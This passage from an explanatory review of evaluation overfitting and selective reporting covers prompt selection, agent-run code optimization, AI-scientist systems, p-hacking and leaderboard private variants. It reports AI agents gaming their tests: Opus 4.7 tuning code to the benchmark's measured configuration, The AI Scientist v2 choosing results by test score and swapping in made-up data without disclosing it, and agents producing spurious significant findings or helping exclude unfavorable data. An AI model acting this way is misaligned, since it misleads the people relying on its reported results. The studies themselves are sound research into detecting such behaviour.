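### Repeated splits

The study's remedy, SIREN, keeps the questions that choose a prompt apart from the questions that evaluate it. It works as follows:

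1. Finish the search and freeze the shortlist of prompts.
2. Take a pool of questions that the search never used, and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Score every prompt on the scoring half, and give higher scorers more weight.
4. Score the prompts on the held-out half, and take the average using the weights from step 3.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random splits (ten in the main experiments), and average the results.
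6. Calculate a confidence interval by randomly changing how much each question counts, allowing for its effect on both the weights and the held-out scores.

In any one split, a lucky result on the scoring half can't raise the held-out score. Using many splits also makes the result depend less on one lucky division of the questions. In the simulation with 50 equal candidates, SIREN's 95% intervals contained the true value about 94% of the time.

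SIREN's estimate applies to the weighted random choice, but most teams release the single prompt that scored highest. These teams can choose one winner in each split and average the winners' held-out scores, as in the ten-split comparison. The mathematical guarantee for SIREN's intervals doesn't cover this version, because a tiny change in scores can change which prompt wins. In another simulation, with prompts of nearly equal quality, this version's intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time.

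Both versions measure how good a team's shortlist is, but they don't repeat the original search, so they can't measure how good a shortlist the same search would produce if it were run again.

### Prompt changes that help one task and hurt another

Even an accurate overall score can hide damage to one part of a system. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) tested whether prompt additions that sound generally helpful actually help. The experiment ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three tasks with 30 cases each: extracting facts into JSON (a strict format that other programs can read), answering questions from a supplied text with citations, and following instructions about format and refusals.

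Commey compared a minimal prompt with four expanded versions. One added a short instruction wrapper, which changed the result by at most two cases on any task. The table gives the number of cases passed out of 30 for the other prompts. The "task-preserving guidance" told the model to keep to the format and sources each task required.

| Model and task | Minimal prompt | General rules added | Full system prompt | Task-preserving guidance |
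|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Llama 3, cited answers | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Llama 3, instructions | 20 | 20 | 24 | 24 |
| Qwen 2.5, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen 2.5, cited answers | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen 2.5, instructions | 20 | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The same general rules raised Qwen's extraction result from 4 to 22 but cut its cited answers from 26 to 9. They slightly improved Llama's cited answers, so a developer couldn't have predicted Qwen's drop by testing Llama.

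Suppose a team using trial and error judges its prompts for Qwen by the total over all 90 cases. The full system prompt raises that total from 50 to 65, so the team keeps the prompt, even though the number of acceptable cited answers has fallen from 26 to 16. The total is correct, and the team has already run the test cases that reveal this drop, but it will notice the drop only if it looks at each task separately.

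The experiment is small. Commey ran each case once, wrote both the prompts and the tests, and generated many of the cases from templates, so the cases are not fully independent. Changes of three or four cases may well be due to chance, but a fall from 26 to 9 is hard to explain by chance. The checks for cited answers looked for a citation marker and certain expected words, so an accurate answer without its marker counted as a failure.

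Scoring rules may matter as much as prompts. In an earlier, smaller version of the experiment, Llama 3 passed all 20 extraction cases with the baseline prompt and 90% with the improved one. The later experiment found the opposite. Its tests rejected any answer with text or formatting around the JSON, which was the main reason the minimal prompt failed. A team whose software can strip out the extra text might not need the improved prompt.

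### Writing tests for errors already observed

Commey recommends running a set of tests for each task before releasing any prompt change, but a team must still decide which tests to write. Some software developers write tests before building a feature. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Q: Should I practice eval-driven development?*, advise against this for language models, which can fail in too many ways to list in advance. They suggest examining real outputs first and writing tests for the errors found there. They make an exception for requirements that are clear from the start, such as never mentioning a competitor.

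This is sensible advice for a team with limited time, since common failures tend to turn up first. Each test also stays useful after the repair, because the team can rerun it to check whether a later change has brought the error back.

But a prompt change can also break something that has always worked, and a team that writes tests only for past errors may not have a test that catches it. With the minimal prompt, Qwen passed 26 of the 30 cited-answer cases. A developer who looked for errors at that stage would have found most of them in extraction, written tests for extraction, and added the general rules to fix it. Those tests would have shown a large improvement while the cited answers got much worse. To catch this, the developer would have had to keep some ordinary cases that the system already handled correctly and rerun them after every change.

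## Experiments in which AI agents run the loop

AI agents are language models that write and run code on their own. Researchers can rerun an agent's trial and error to find out how much it depended on the test, because they can restart the agent with no memory of earlier runs and change one condition, such as how much feedback it gets. They can't do this with human developers, who remember the scores they have seen. An agent can also try hundreds of candidates, and researchers can log every program it writes and every score it receives. In these experiments, agents hardly inflated their scores on large tests, but some of their best results failed in conditions that the tests left out.

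### Programs tuned to the measured cases

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had three language models speed up programs for graphics processors. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The 22 tasks came from scientific computing and cryptography, and each started from a working program. A task also had several configurations, which are settings such as the size of the input or the prime number used in the arithmetic. The description told the model to write a program that would work for any configuration. Each run went as follows:

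1. Give the model the task description, the best program so far and the results of its last attempt.
2. Have it write a new version.
3. Run that version on the measured configurations (usually three), check the answers and record the speed.
4. Keep the new version only if every answer is correct and the average speed has risen.
5. After 10 to 15 rounds, run the final program once on a configuration that the loop never used.

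Of 65 runs, 53 produced a program at least 5% faster than the original on the measured configurations. On the unseen configuration, 37 of those programs were also at least 5% faster. Of the other 16 (30%), ten were slower than the original, two gave wrong answers, and four ran at about the original speed. The table shows five of these 16 failures and one success.

| Task and model | Speed on measured cases | Speed on the unseen case | Explanation |
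|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck, Opus 4.7 | 8.14× | 0.90× | Fast code only for the measured setting |
| Lookup proof, Gemini 3.1 | 36.5× | Wrong answers | Error in code that never ran during the search |
| Binary multiplication, Opus 4.7 | 2.10× | 0.34× | Shared routine too heavy for the unseen case |
| Bucket sums, Gemini 3.1 | 6.87× | 1.02× | Method suited only to evenly spread data |
| Number transform, Gemini 3.1 | 1.40× | 1.01× | Hardware already at its limit |
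| Lookup proof, GPT-5.5 | 46.0× | 27.2× | Improvement carried over |

Sumcheck is a method used in cryptographic proofs, and this task was to compute one round of it by multiplying together the entries of d tables. In every measured configuration, d was 2. In the fourth round of development, Opus 4.7 added a branch that runs a short calculation with three multiplications for each pair of entries if d is 2, and a general loop otherwise. The model described d = 2 as "the benchmark case." The measured speed rose, so the new version replaced the old one.

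The unseen configuration had d = 3 and a different prime, so the program had to use the general loop, which no round had timed. On this configuration, the program ran at 0.90 times the speed of the original. GPT-5.5's program for the same task was 10.1 times faster on the measured cases and 4.28 times faster on the unseen one, so a speedup was possible on the unseen case too.

The task description prohibited hard-coding the configuration's values. Opus 4.7's program complied with this rule because it reads d at run time and then chooses a branch. Many human programmers would also write a fast path for a common case, and users who only need d = 2 would benefit. But a developer who looked only at the 8.14-fold speedup would have no reason to suspect that the program had become slower for everyone else.

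The program with the 36.5-fold speedup had a worse problem, an error that the search could not detect. The lookup task checks that values come from a given table, and its program has to support two different primes. All the measured configurations used the first prime, so Gemini's code for the second never ran during the search and could not affect the score. One constant in that code was off by 5 in about nine billion, and the program gave wrong answers when the final check used the second prime. GPT-5.5 wrote the same part of the program with the right constant.

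### What went wrong in the 16 failures

A language model sorted the failures by cause under fixed rules, and Gallego reviewed the results. Nine programs were tuned only for the measured configurations, as in the sumcheck example. Two had errors in code that the search never ran. Three used methods that suited the measured data or input sizes but not the unseen case. The last two failures were harmless because the hardware was already near its limit on the unseen configuration, so no program could have run much faster.

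Reading the code would reveal many of these problems, since a branch such as "if d is 2" is easy to find. It would probably not reveal the problem in the binary multiplication program, which has no such branch. Opus 4.7 had rewritten a routine to use a small table of stored values. The measured configurations used this routine three times in each thread (one of the many small jobs that a graphics processor runs at once). The unseen configuration used it 15 times, which overflowed the processor's fastest memory and made the program three times slower than the original. In ten rounds, the model never mentioned the unseen type of calculation.

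Checking only for correct answers would miss most of the failures too. Of the nine programs tuned to the measured cases, eight gave correct answers on the unseen configuration but ran slower than the original.

The 30% rate depends on what counts as a failure. If the two harmless cases don't count, it is 26%. But three task descriptions had accidentally revealed the unseen configuration, so four of the 37 successes passed the final check because the model knew what the check would be. One description gave the possible primes as "3329 or 8380417," and GPT-5.5 wrote separate code for each. If these four count as failures and the two harmless cases don't, the rate is 34%.

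To find out whether the descriptions had caused this, Gallego reran the three tasks with each model, once with the revealing details and once without. With the details, four of the nine final programs contained special code for the unseen configuration. Without them, the four corresponding programs had no such code, but one other program did. GPT-5.5 had tuned that program for a range of possible settings that included the unseen one, a public standard, and the program was about 21 times faster on the unseen case. Keeping a test case secret therefore offers little protection if a model can guess it.

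The effect of the details on speed is less clear. Seven of the nine programs passed the final check with the details, and eight passed without them. On the task with the two primes, removing the details cut GPT-5.5's speed on the unseen case from 2.31 times the original to 0.68 times. But the other two models failed that check with the details and passed it without them. Each combination had only one run, so these differences may be due to chance.

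The same caution applies to the whole study, which used one type of chip and usually one run per model and task. Gallego repeated three of the Opus 4.7 runs. In the repeated sumcheck run, the model wrote no branch for d = 2 but sped up multiplication only for the measured prime, and the program again ran at 0.89 times the original speed on the unseen case. In another repeat, the program again worked well on the unseen case. In the third, the model failed to beat the original program at all. The 30% figure is therefore rough, although the individual failures are well documented.

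### Choosing test cases that a program cannot name

Gallego also proved a limit on how much a program can gain by recognizing particular test cases. Suppose a program has special code for at most L cases, no case has a probability above μ, and special code changes the score on a case by at most σ. If the loop measures N randomly drawn cases, the expected score inflation is at most

2σL√(μ/N).

Suppose the cases are input sizes drawn from about 100,000 equally likely values. If the program has special code for 128 of those values and the loop measures 2,048 cases, the limit is under 2% of σ. If there are only three possible primes, the program has special code for all three, and the loop measures three cases, the limit is 2σ, which gives no protection.

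Developers can therefore choose an unseen case from a large range of values, so that nobody would guess it. Two of the final checks in Gallego's experiment used grids 192 and 1,536 cells wide, and these exposed tuned programs because the models had written special code for powers of two. The proof does not cover a program like the one for bucket sums, which has no special code for any case but relies on the data being evenly spread. Catching that failure requires a test with unevenly spread data.

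### Strategies that fit in a short prompt

The experiments in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* gave a much more reassuring result. Claude Opus agents developed models on eight datasets, for tasks including predicting income from census data, recognizing images and modeling language. An agent edited the training code, trained a model, saw its validation score and tried again, in some cases for several hundred rounds. Scores on held-out data, which the agent never saw, stayed close to the validation scores on all eight.

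The researchers suspected that there was so little overfitting because the agents' strategies were simple enough to describe briefly. They tested this as follows:

1. Each time the agent set a new best score, a second agent read its log and summarized the winning strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).
2. A third agent received only this summary and the training data. It could not see the validation set, the first agent's code or its log.
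3. The third agent trained a model from the summary, and the researchers compared its validation score with the first agent's.

For one language task, the summary named a ready-made model and gave the learning rate, the batch size and a few other settings. For another, it was shorthand that began "12L 768", meaning a network with 12 layers of width 768. With 32 tokens, the third agent scored no more than 5% worse than the original in 38 of 41 cases. The three exceptions were on the image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

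The 5% margin is easy to meet on some tasks. Agents with an empty summary averaged 91.1% accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive and 79.2% at predicting income. The best accuracies in a related experiment were 94.3% and 81.9%, so an agent with an empty summary would probably have passed on both. The gene-expression dataset is a harder test, because an empty summary gave 61.8% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the best strategies. The 32-token summaries passed on this dataset all four times.

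The researchers also replaced the first agent's validation score with a single bit indicating whether its latest model had beaten the best so far, a stricter version of the Ladder. On held-out data from all eight datasets, with three runs per dataset, agents given the bit did as well as agents given full scores, or slightly better. The researchers suggest that the agents were mostly choosing between approaches that differed enough for one bit to reveal the better one.

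Restricting feedback also made it possible to calculate how far off the validation scores could be. On the five classification datasets, the 95% confidence limits were within about 0.6 to 2.5 points of the validation score, for up to 50 attempts and seven improvements. Validation and held-out accuracy actually differed by at most 1.9 points.

### Deliberate overfitting

If short summaries work because the strategies are sound, the summaries should fail when an agent has exploited the validation set. To test this, the researchers told new agents to maximize the validation score by any means and let them read the individual validation examples. For some datasets, the researchers also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The agents soon began training their models on the validation examples.

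At 38 of the 102 points where an agent set a new record, the validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score. In all 38 cases, a fresh agent with a 128-token summary failed to match the validation score. It also failed in 6 of the other 64 cases, which were false alarms.

This shows that the method can detect blatant overfitting, but the test was easy. The fresh agent had no validation data, so it could not have copied the main trick no matter how long its summary was. The experiment doesn't show whether a short summary would expose an agent that had overfitted more subtly, by using hundreds of scores without seeing the examples they were computed on.

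The model might also have learned something about these well-known public datasets before the experiment, and limits on summaries and feedback cannot prevent this. The researchers think this is unlikely to explain the results, because the agents needed many rounds to improve. They add that datasets newer than the model would be a better test.

### Why both results can be right

The two studies measured different gaps. The compression experiments measured only score inflation, while Gallego's final check also included the effect of distribution shift.

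In the compression experiments, the researchers randomly split most of the evaluation data into a validation half and a held-out half, so the two halves differed only by chance. The validation sets were large, with at least 5,000 examples in the main experiments. Theory and the results from the rebuilt test sets both suggest that score inflation should be small under these conditions.

In Gallego's experiment, distribution shift probably mattered much more than score inflation. The unseen configuration differed by design from the measured ones, often in ways that changed the arithmetic. Luck cannot explain an 8.14-fold speedup, because repeated timings varied by less than 1% on three of the four tasks Gallego checked. The sumcheck program would almost certainly have shown about the same speedup on new inputs with d = 2 and the same prime.

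A short description does not protect against failure in new conditions. For example, the instruction "Use a fast path when d is 2" fits easily in 32 tokens. A fresh agent could follow it, reproduce most of the speedup on the measured cases, and write a program that is slow when d is 3. The description-length bound does not apply to d = 3 if every test case has d = 2.

The compression experiments are somewhat reassuring for developers who use agents to tune a model on thousands of representative examples. Gallego's case is closer to the situation of developers whose agents write software that must work in many settings, but who measure it in only three.

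### AI scientists that select by test score

Some AI systems carry out a whole research project, from planning the experiments to writing the paper, and must decide which of their own results to develop or report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined how two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, make that choice. They invented a task that neither system could have encountered before, in which a model must work out the hidden rule that separates two groups of colored shapes.

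They took five candidates from each of 20 projects, chosen so that the five ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score, and asked each system to choose again. A system that selected properly, by validation score, would make the same choices as before. The table shows how often each system chose the candidates with the best and worst training and validation scores, over 200 trials per condition.

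| System and candidate | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore used the test set to choose among candidates. The reversed scores were artificial, and a careful researcher might distrust a candidate that did well in validation but badly on the test. But The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst validation score about half the time, which is hard to justify as caution.

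Luo and colleagues did not measure how much this inflated the reported scores. The inflation may have been small, since each choice was among five candidates and the test set had 10,000 examples. When Fregonara and colleagues chose among 30 settings on a test set of about that size, the inflation averaged 0.12 points.

In another experiment, which found a larger problem, Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the validation and test sets, so even a model that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that a system had used the test answers. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of its 20 runs. In these runs it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, though it had not trained on the test data. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of its runs.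 Its papers did not disclose the replacement, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes omitted it too, so a reader would have taken the scores as results on the original test.

### What an auditor can learn from the logs

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect such flaws. It looked for four problems: a poor choice of benchmark, leaked test data, misuse of metrics, and selecting results after seeing the test scores. For each problem, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had that problem.

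The auditor was right 51.4% of the time when it had only the finished paper, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Its accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80.0% for leaked data and from 53.5% to 70.0% for selection by test score.

Even with the logs, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If only 10 in 100 projects had a given flaw, it would find about eight of them and also flag 27 of the other 90, so more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false. Luo and colleagues also added some of the flaws by hand and edited the logs to match, which may have made those flaws easier or harder to find than natural ones. A stronger model or a human expert might do better, but neither could recover information that a paper omits.

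Reading the logs can also clear an agent of suspicion. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days to answer each. They reviewed its logs and code and found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent experiments. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them, and reported negative results. When a replication seemed to reverse one finding, the agent checked its statistics and found an error.

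The agents reported their work honestly, but their research had flaws. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, and one complained of "post hoc choices" in the experiments. Kirgis and colleagues also found that the agents gave up promising ideas after small, weak tests. The study had only two main runs, too few to show how often agents misreport their work, but it does show that a long search with many failures can end without a misleading claim.

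### Replaying an agent to correct its results

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, found far more selective reporting when they asked for a striking result. They gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result between 54% and 98% of the time, depending on the model. A valid test at the usual threshold, a p-value of 0.05 or less, would do so 5% of the time. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect.)

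One simulation was a trial of an employment program with nine outcomes, such as earnings and health, each measured twice. If those 18 measurements were independent, at least one would be significant by chance in about 60% of datasets. The agents could also choose which participants to include and which other factors to adjust for. They could reach such rates without fabricating anything, and the request for a compelling finding encouraged them to try different outcomes and analyses.

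Some agents tried to correct for the number of analyses they had run. This failed because the results had already influenced which analyses they ran and counted. Gunsilius and colleagues instead estimate the effect of selection by restarting the agent:

1. Draw many random subsamples of the original data, each perhaps a tenth of its size.
2. Run the agent's final analysis on each subsample. Separate the subsamples where its p-value is at least as small as the reported one from the rest.
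3. Restart the agent on subsamples from both groups, with the original instructions and no memory, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.
4. Use these two frequencies to correct the reported p-value.

If the reported p-value is p, and the agent chooses the same analysis in a share a of the favorable subsamples and a share b of the others, then

corrected p-value = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

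Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03 and repeats its analysis in 60% of the favorable subsamples but only 20% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.194), or about 0.085, which is no longer significant. If the agent repeats the analysis equally often in both groups, its choice does not depend on the result and the p-value stays at 0.03.

In simulations, the correction reduced the false positive rate to about 5%. On real data from a well-known minimum wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same analysis whatever the result. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant as it was overall. It had explicitly tried to limit its search, so an agent's account of how carefully it searched is a poor substitute for replaying the agent.

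Unlike the estimate of score inflation for the twenty prompts, this correction doesn't depend on the number of attempts or the correlation between them, because the replays measure how much the results influenced the agent's choice. Gunsilius and colleagues developed the method for p-values, so a team would have to adapt it to correct a benchmark score.

The method needs hundreds of replays for a single result, 240 per dataset in several of the experiments. It also assumes that the agent behaves similarly on small and large samples, that it chooses the same analysis often enough to count, and that it describes its analysis accurately. The second assumption can fail when the request is open-ended, because the agent may choose a different analysis almost every time. The subsamples all come from the original data, so replays cannot show whether a result would hold in another population.

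Replays also account only for the agent's choices. The method assumes that the researcher wrote the instructions without looking at the data and did not change them afterward. If the researcher tries ten sets of instructions and keeps the set that gives the most striking answer, restarting the agent with that set does not correct for having tried the other nine.

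## Unreported attempts: evidence from papers, leaderboards and product experiments

Gunsilius and colleagues could restart an AI agent to see how often it would have chosen a different analysis. Researchers can't do this with the people who wrote a paper or tuned a commercial model, and readers usually see only the version that worked. Evidence about the other versions comes from simulations, audits that compare papers with one another, and a few cases in which someone could observe the discarded attempts.

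### How four choices turn 5% into 61%

In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn introduced the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices such as when to stop collecting data and which observations to exclude, where several options are often defensible. In about 30 psychology articles, they found that some researchers discarded reaction times below 100 milliseconds as too fast, while others used cutoffs of 150, 200 or 300. A researcher can try several such rules and report the one that "worked" without fabricating anything.

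They measured the effect by simulating experiments on random numbers, so every significant result was a false positive. When the analysis is fixed in advance, the false positive rate is 5%. The table shows how often a researcher with more freedom could find at least one false positive when each group starts with 20 people. The last column lists similar choices in model development.

| Choice left open | False positives | Similar choice for a model developer |
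|---|---|---|
| Report either of two outcomes, or their average | 9.5% | Which benchmark to report |
| Add ten people per group if the first result isn't significant | 7.7% | Whether to train a few more copies |
| Adjust for gender or not | 11.7% | How to clean the data |
| Drop one of three groups or keep it | 12.6% | Which datasets to leave out |
| All four | 60.7% | |

The combined rate is so high because the options multiply. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three ways to handle gender and four ways to compare the groups could make 72 different analyses. Checking the results repeatedly can produce false effects even with a single analysis. One simulated researcher started with ten people per group and tested again each time one more person was added to each group, stopping at the first significant result or at 50 per group. This procedure found a false effect 22% of the time.

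Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment that produced an absurd result. After adjusting for their fathers' ages, students who had listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger, by date of birth, than students who had heard another song (p = 0.040).

### Misleading results from a single analysis

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that a researcher can have the same problem after running only one analysis. They, in effect, treat the result of a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of choices in the analysis. A researcher who searches deliberately calculates T for many values of φ and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think most researchers instead calculate T(y; φ(y)). These researchers run one test, but would have run a different one if the data had been different.

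Suppose a researcher expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a mathematics problem depending on whether it is about health care or the military. The data show this pattern among men but not among women, so the researcher runs a significance test on the men's data and explains that men are more ideological. If the pattern had appeared only among women, the researcher could have tested the women's data instead and explained that women are more sensitive to context. A p-value is correct only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data showed, so it is wrong here even though the researcher ran only one test.

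The list of about 501¹⁹ possible prompts, from the mathematics of adaptive choice, rests on the same reasoning.

*The Statistical Crisis in Science* (American Scientist, 2014), a revised version of the essay, describes how the psychologists Brian Nosek, Jeffrey Spies and Matt Motyl checked one of their own results. They had found that political extremists tended to see shades of gray as closer to black or white. Before publishing, they repeated the study on a large new sample, with the analysis fixed in advance. The repeat had a 99% chance of a significant result if their first estimate was right, but it gave a p-value of 0.59.

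### Where the comparison with psychology weakens

Suppose a team compares a new prompt with the old one and finds no overall difference, but notices that the new prompt does better on long questions and adopts it for those. The team made only one choice, and for a sensible reason, but it would have adopted the prompt for short questions if the advantage had appeared there. This is a forking path, and the advantage may be due to chance.

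The team can find out much more easily than a psychologist can. It can run both prompts on a few hundred new long questions, perhaps within an hour, while Nosek and his colleagues had to recruit people. Many model tests also have thousands of cases rather than 20 people per group, so chance differences are smaller. These advantages help explain why researchers found so little score inflation when they rebuilt large test sets.

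New test questions are less useful for checking a claim that one training method is better than another. If developers tuned the new method for a month and the old one for an afternoon, the new model will probably still lead on fresh data. The lead is real, but it may come from the extra tuning rather than the method. Checking this requires tuning the old method as thoroughly and retraining a model with it, which can take far more work and compute than rescoring a finished model.

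### Weak baselines

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) is one of several audits that have looked for this problem. It examined optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Many papers claimed that a new optimizer trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. But several had copied their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a model from 2020. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a small model.

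The researchers then tuned AdamW and ten alternatives with equal care. No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and for the largest models tested, with 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup was only about 1.1 times. The best new optimizers therefore do improve on AdamW, but by much less than their papers claimed. Giving every optimizer the same settings isn't a fair comparison either, because the best value of one setting, weight decay, was about 0.6 for an optimizer called Lion and 0.1 for AdamW.

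Wen and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Schmidt and others, which had already concluded that unequal tuning could explain most of the speedups claimed for optimizers at the time.

The choice of baseline can matter even more when developers speed up existing code. In an example from *AutoTuneBench* (2026), an automated search produced a program 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version, but only 2.03 times as fast as the reasonable version that the search improved.

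Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, looked for weak baselines across graph learning, the field of machine learning that deals with networks such as molecules or linked web pages. Ritzert used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers, then checked whether another paper had already published a better result for the same method on the same dataset. In 67.1% of the papers, at least one result was significantly worse than a published one. In 38.5% of cases, substituting the better figure closed at least half the gap between that method and the best known result.

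The 67.1% figure probably overstates the problem. The papers contributed an average of 31 results each, so many would have at least one weak result by chance, and Ritzert did not correct for this. The comparison figure is also the best from many papers, which favors lucky runs, and some papers may have used different test procedures. The share of individual results that were weak is more informative, and it reached 29.6% on the worst dataset, which is hard to attribute to chance alone. The problem was less common on a group of benchmarks with a maintained public leaderboard, where researchers can easily look up the best known result.

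### Missing runs and missing details

In *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction*, Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues (2026) examined a random sample of 101 papers, published from 2019 to 2023, on models that predict which parts of a program contain bugs. They checked for nine types of problem in design or reporting and found 427 instances, with a median of four per paper. Only one paper had none. Almost half gave too little information for others to reproduce the experiment easily.

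These counts don't show that the papers' conclusions are wrong, and they can't show how many attempts went unreported. The papers each compared between one and 34 learning methods, but an auditor can't tell whether a paper that reports three methods tried only those three or tried thirty.

Researchers often have a practical reason for reporting only one training run. Some conferences give authors a checklist with a question about error bars. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) answers that repeating full training runs was not feasible on its computing budget, and *Improved Training Technique for Shortcut Models* (2025) gives a similar reason for not using several random seeds. Both papers tell readers what is missing, but readers still can't tell whether a small lead would hold with a different seed, which Sanchez and colleagues showed to be a real concern in medical imaging.

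Unreported attempts can also make a claim about the finished system false. Differentially private training sets a limit, called the privacy budget, on how much a model can reveal about any person in its data, and each setting that developers try on the private data uses up some of it. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) found that none of the papers it reviewed counted hyperparameter search against this budget. If those searches used the private data, the stated privacy guarantees are too strong, and testing the final model on new data would not reveal this.

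### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors send a question to two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into a rating for each model. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their matches. Companies advertise high ratings, and before April 2025 some had tested several versions privately and published only the best version's rating.

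Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million matches and 243 models. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google had ten between January and March, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

In one simulation, a company tests many variants with an average rating of 1200 and publishes the highest score. The paper's summary puts the gain at about 100 points for ten variants, but its main text gives an inconsistent figure of about 50 points for twenty. The gain depends on how much the variants' scores differ. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second about 27.

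Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores unrelated to the real site. By its own calculation, testing 50 variants with 3,000 votes raises the best score by only about 11 points, and this gain disappears as new votes come in. It added that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024.

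They also pointed out, correctly, that the confidence intervals for the identical copies overlapped. A 17-point gap between two such scores can easily arise by chance, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from it. Each copy's score had a margin of about 21 points either way. If that is a 95% interval, the highest score among 27 identical copies with the same margin would be about 22 points too high on average. The real inflation was therefore probably well below 100 points, but large enough to move a model past several close competitors.

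Variants also differ in quality, and a company that picks a better one has improved its product. The 38-point gap between the two larger Cohere models may partly reflect such a difference. Outsiders can't separate real improvement from luck without knowing how many variants a company tried or how they scored.

### What fresh votes can correct

LMArena promised that if a company tested more than ten models at once, it would label the released model's score provisional until that model had received 2,000 new votes. The site's current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), applies a "preliminary" label to any model that was tested anonymously before release, however many models the company tested. But companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately. The policy doesn't require Arena to publish every variant's score or set a public limit,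 such as three variants at a time, although Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to do both.

Fresh votes reduce errors caused by luck. If a score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 will reduce the error to about 5.5 points, provided that all votes count equally. Fresh votes do not correct for developers tailoring a model to the people who vote. In April 2025 the leaderboard's operators announced, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that the Llama 4 model listed there was a version customized for human preference. They added the publicly available version separately and changed their rules. Further votes on the customized version would have measured its appeal to voters more precisely, but users would have learned little about the model they could download.

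Private testing can also give companies data for such tailoring, because they receive the questions that visitors ask. Singh and colleagues found that a model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% when it was trained without Arena data to 49.9% when 70% of its training examples came from the Arena. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result does not show an equal gain on the live site.

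### Product experiments at Meta

Companies also use experiments to decide which changes to release. In an A/B test, they show a new version of a product to a random group of users and compare that group with the rest. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that helps Meta's staff analyze such tests. The agent decides which analyses to run, but ordinary code calculates the main results, so the language model can't simply invent them.

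In a number of sessions, the agent recommended removing days with unfavorable results, which this design didn't prevent. Some employees asked for this kind of help. One asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant result, and another asked the agent to find a valid reason to remove a date that kept the result from being significant. Such requests occasionally succeeded.

An experimenter can calculate the result for each chosen period correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. If a change has no effect and the experimenter checks four separate weeks, the chance that at least one shows a significant difference at the 5% level is about 19%. With ten independent measures in each week, the chance is 87%. An analyst once needed hours for such a search, but the agent answers each question in seconds.

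Removing a day's data is sometimes right. The same agent investigated a strange result and found within ten minutes that the system had counted some data twice on days when versions of the experiment changed. An experimenter could justify excluding all such days, including the favorable ones, but not excluding a day because of its result, even if someone later thinks of a reason.

Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or periods, exclusions made after seeing results, and experiments extended after someone has looked at the results. Employees may look at any data when debugging, but they should base a release decision on measures, success criteria and a duration chosen before the experiment began. Daley and colleagues show that the agent has given bad advice, but they don't report how often it did so or whether the audits have reduced the problem.

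### Preregistration

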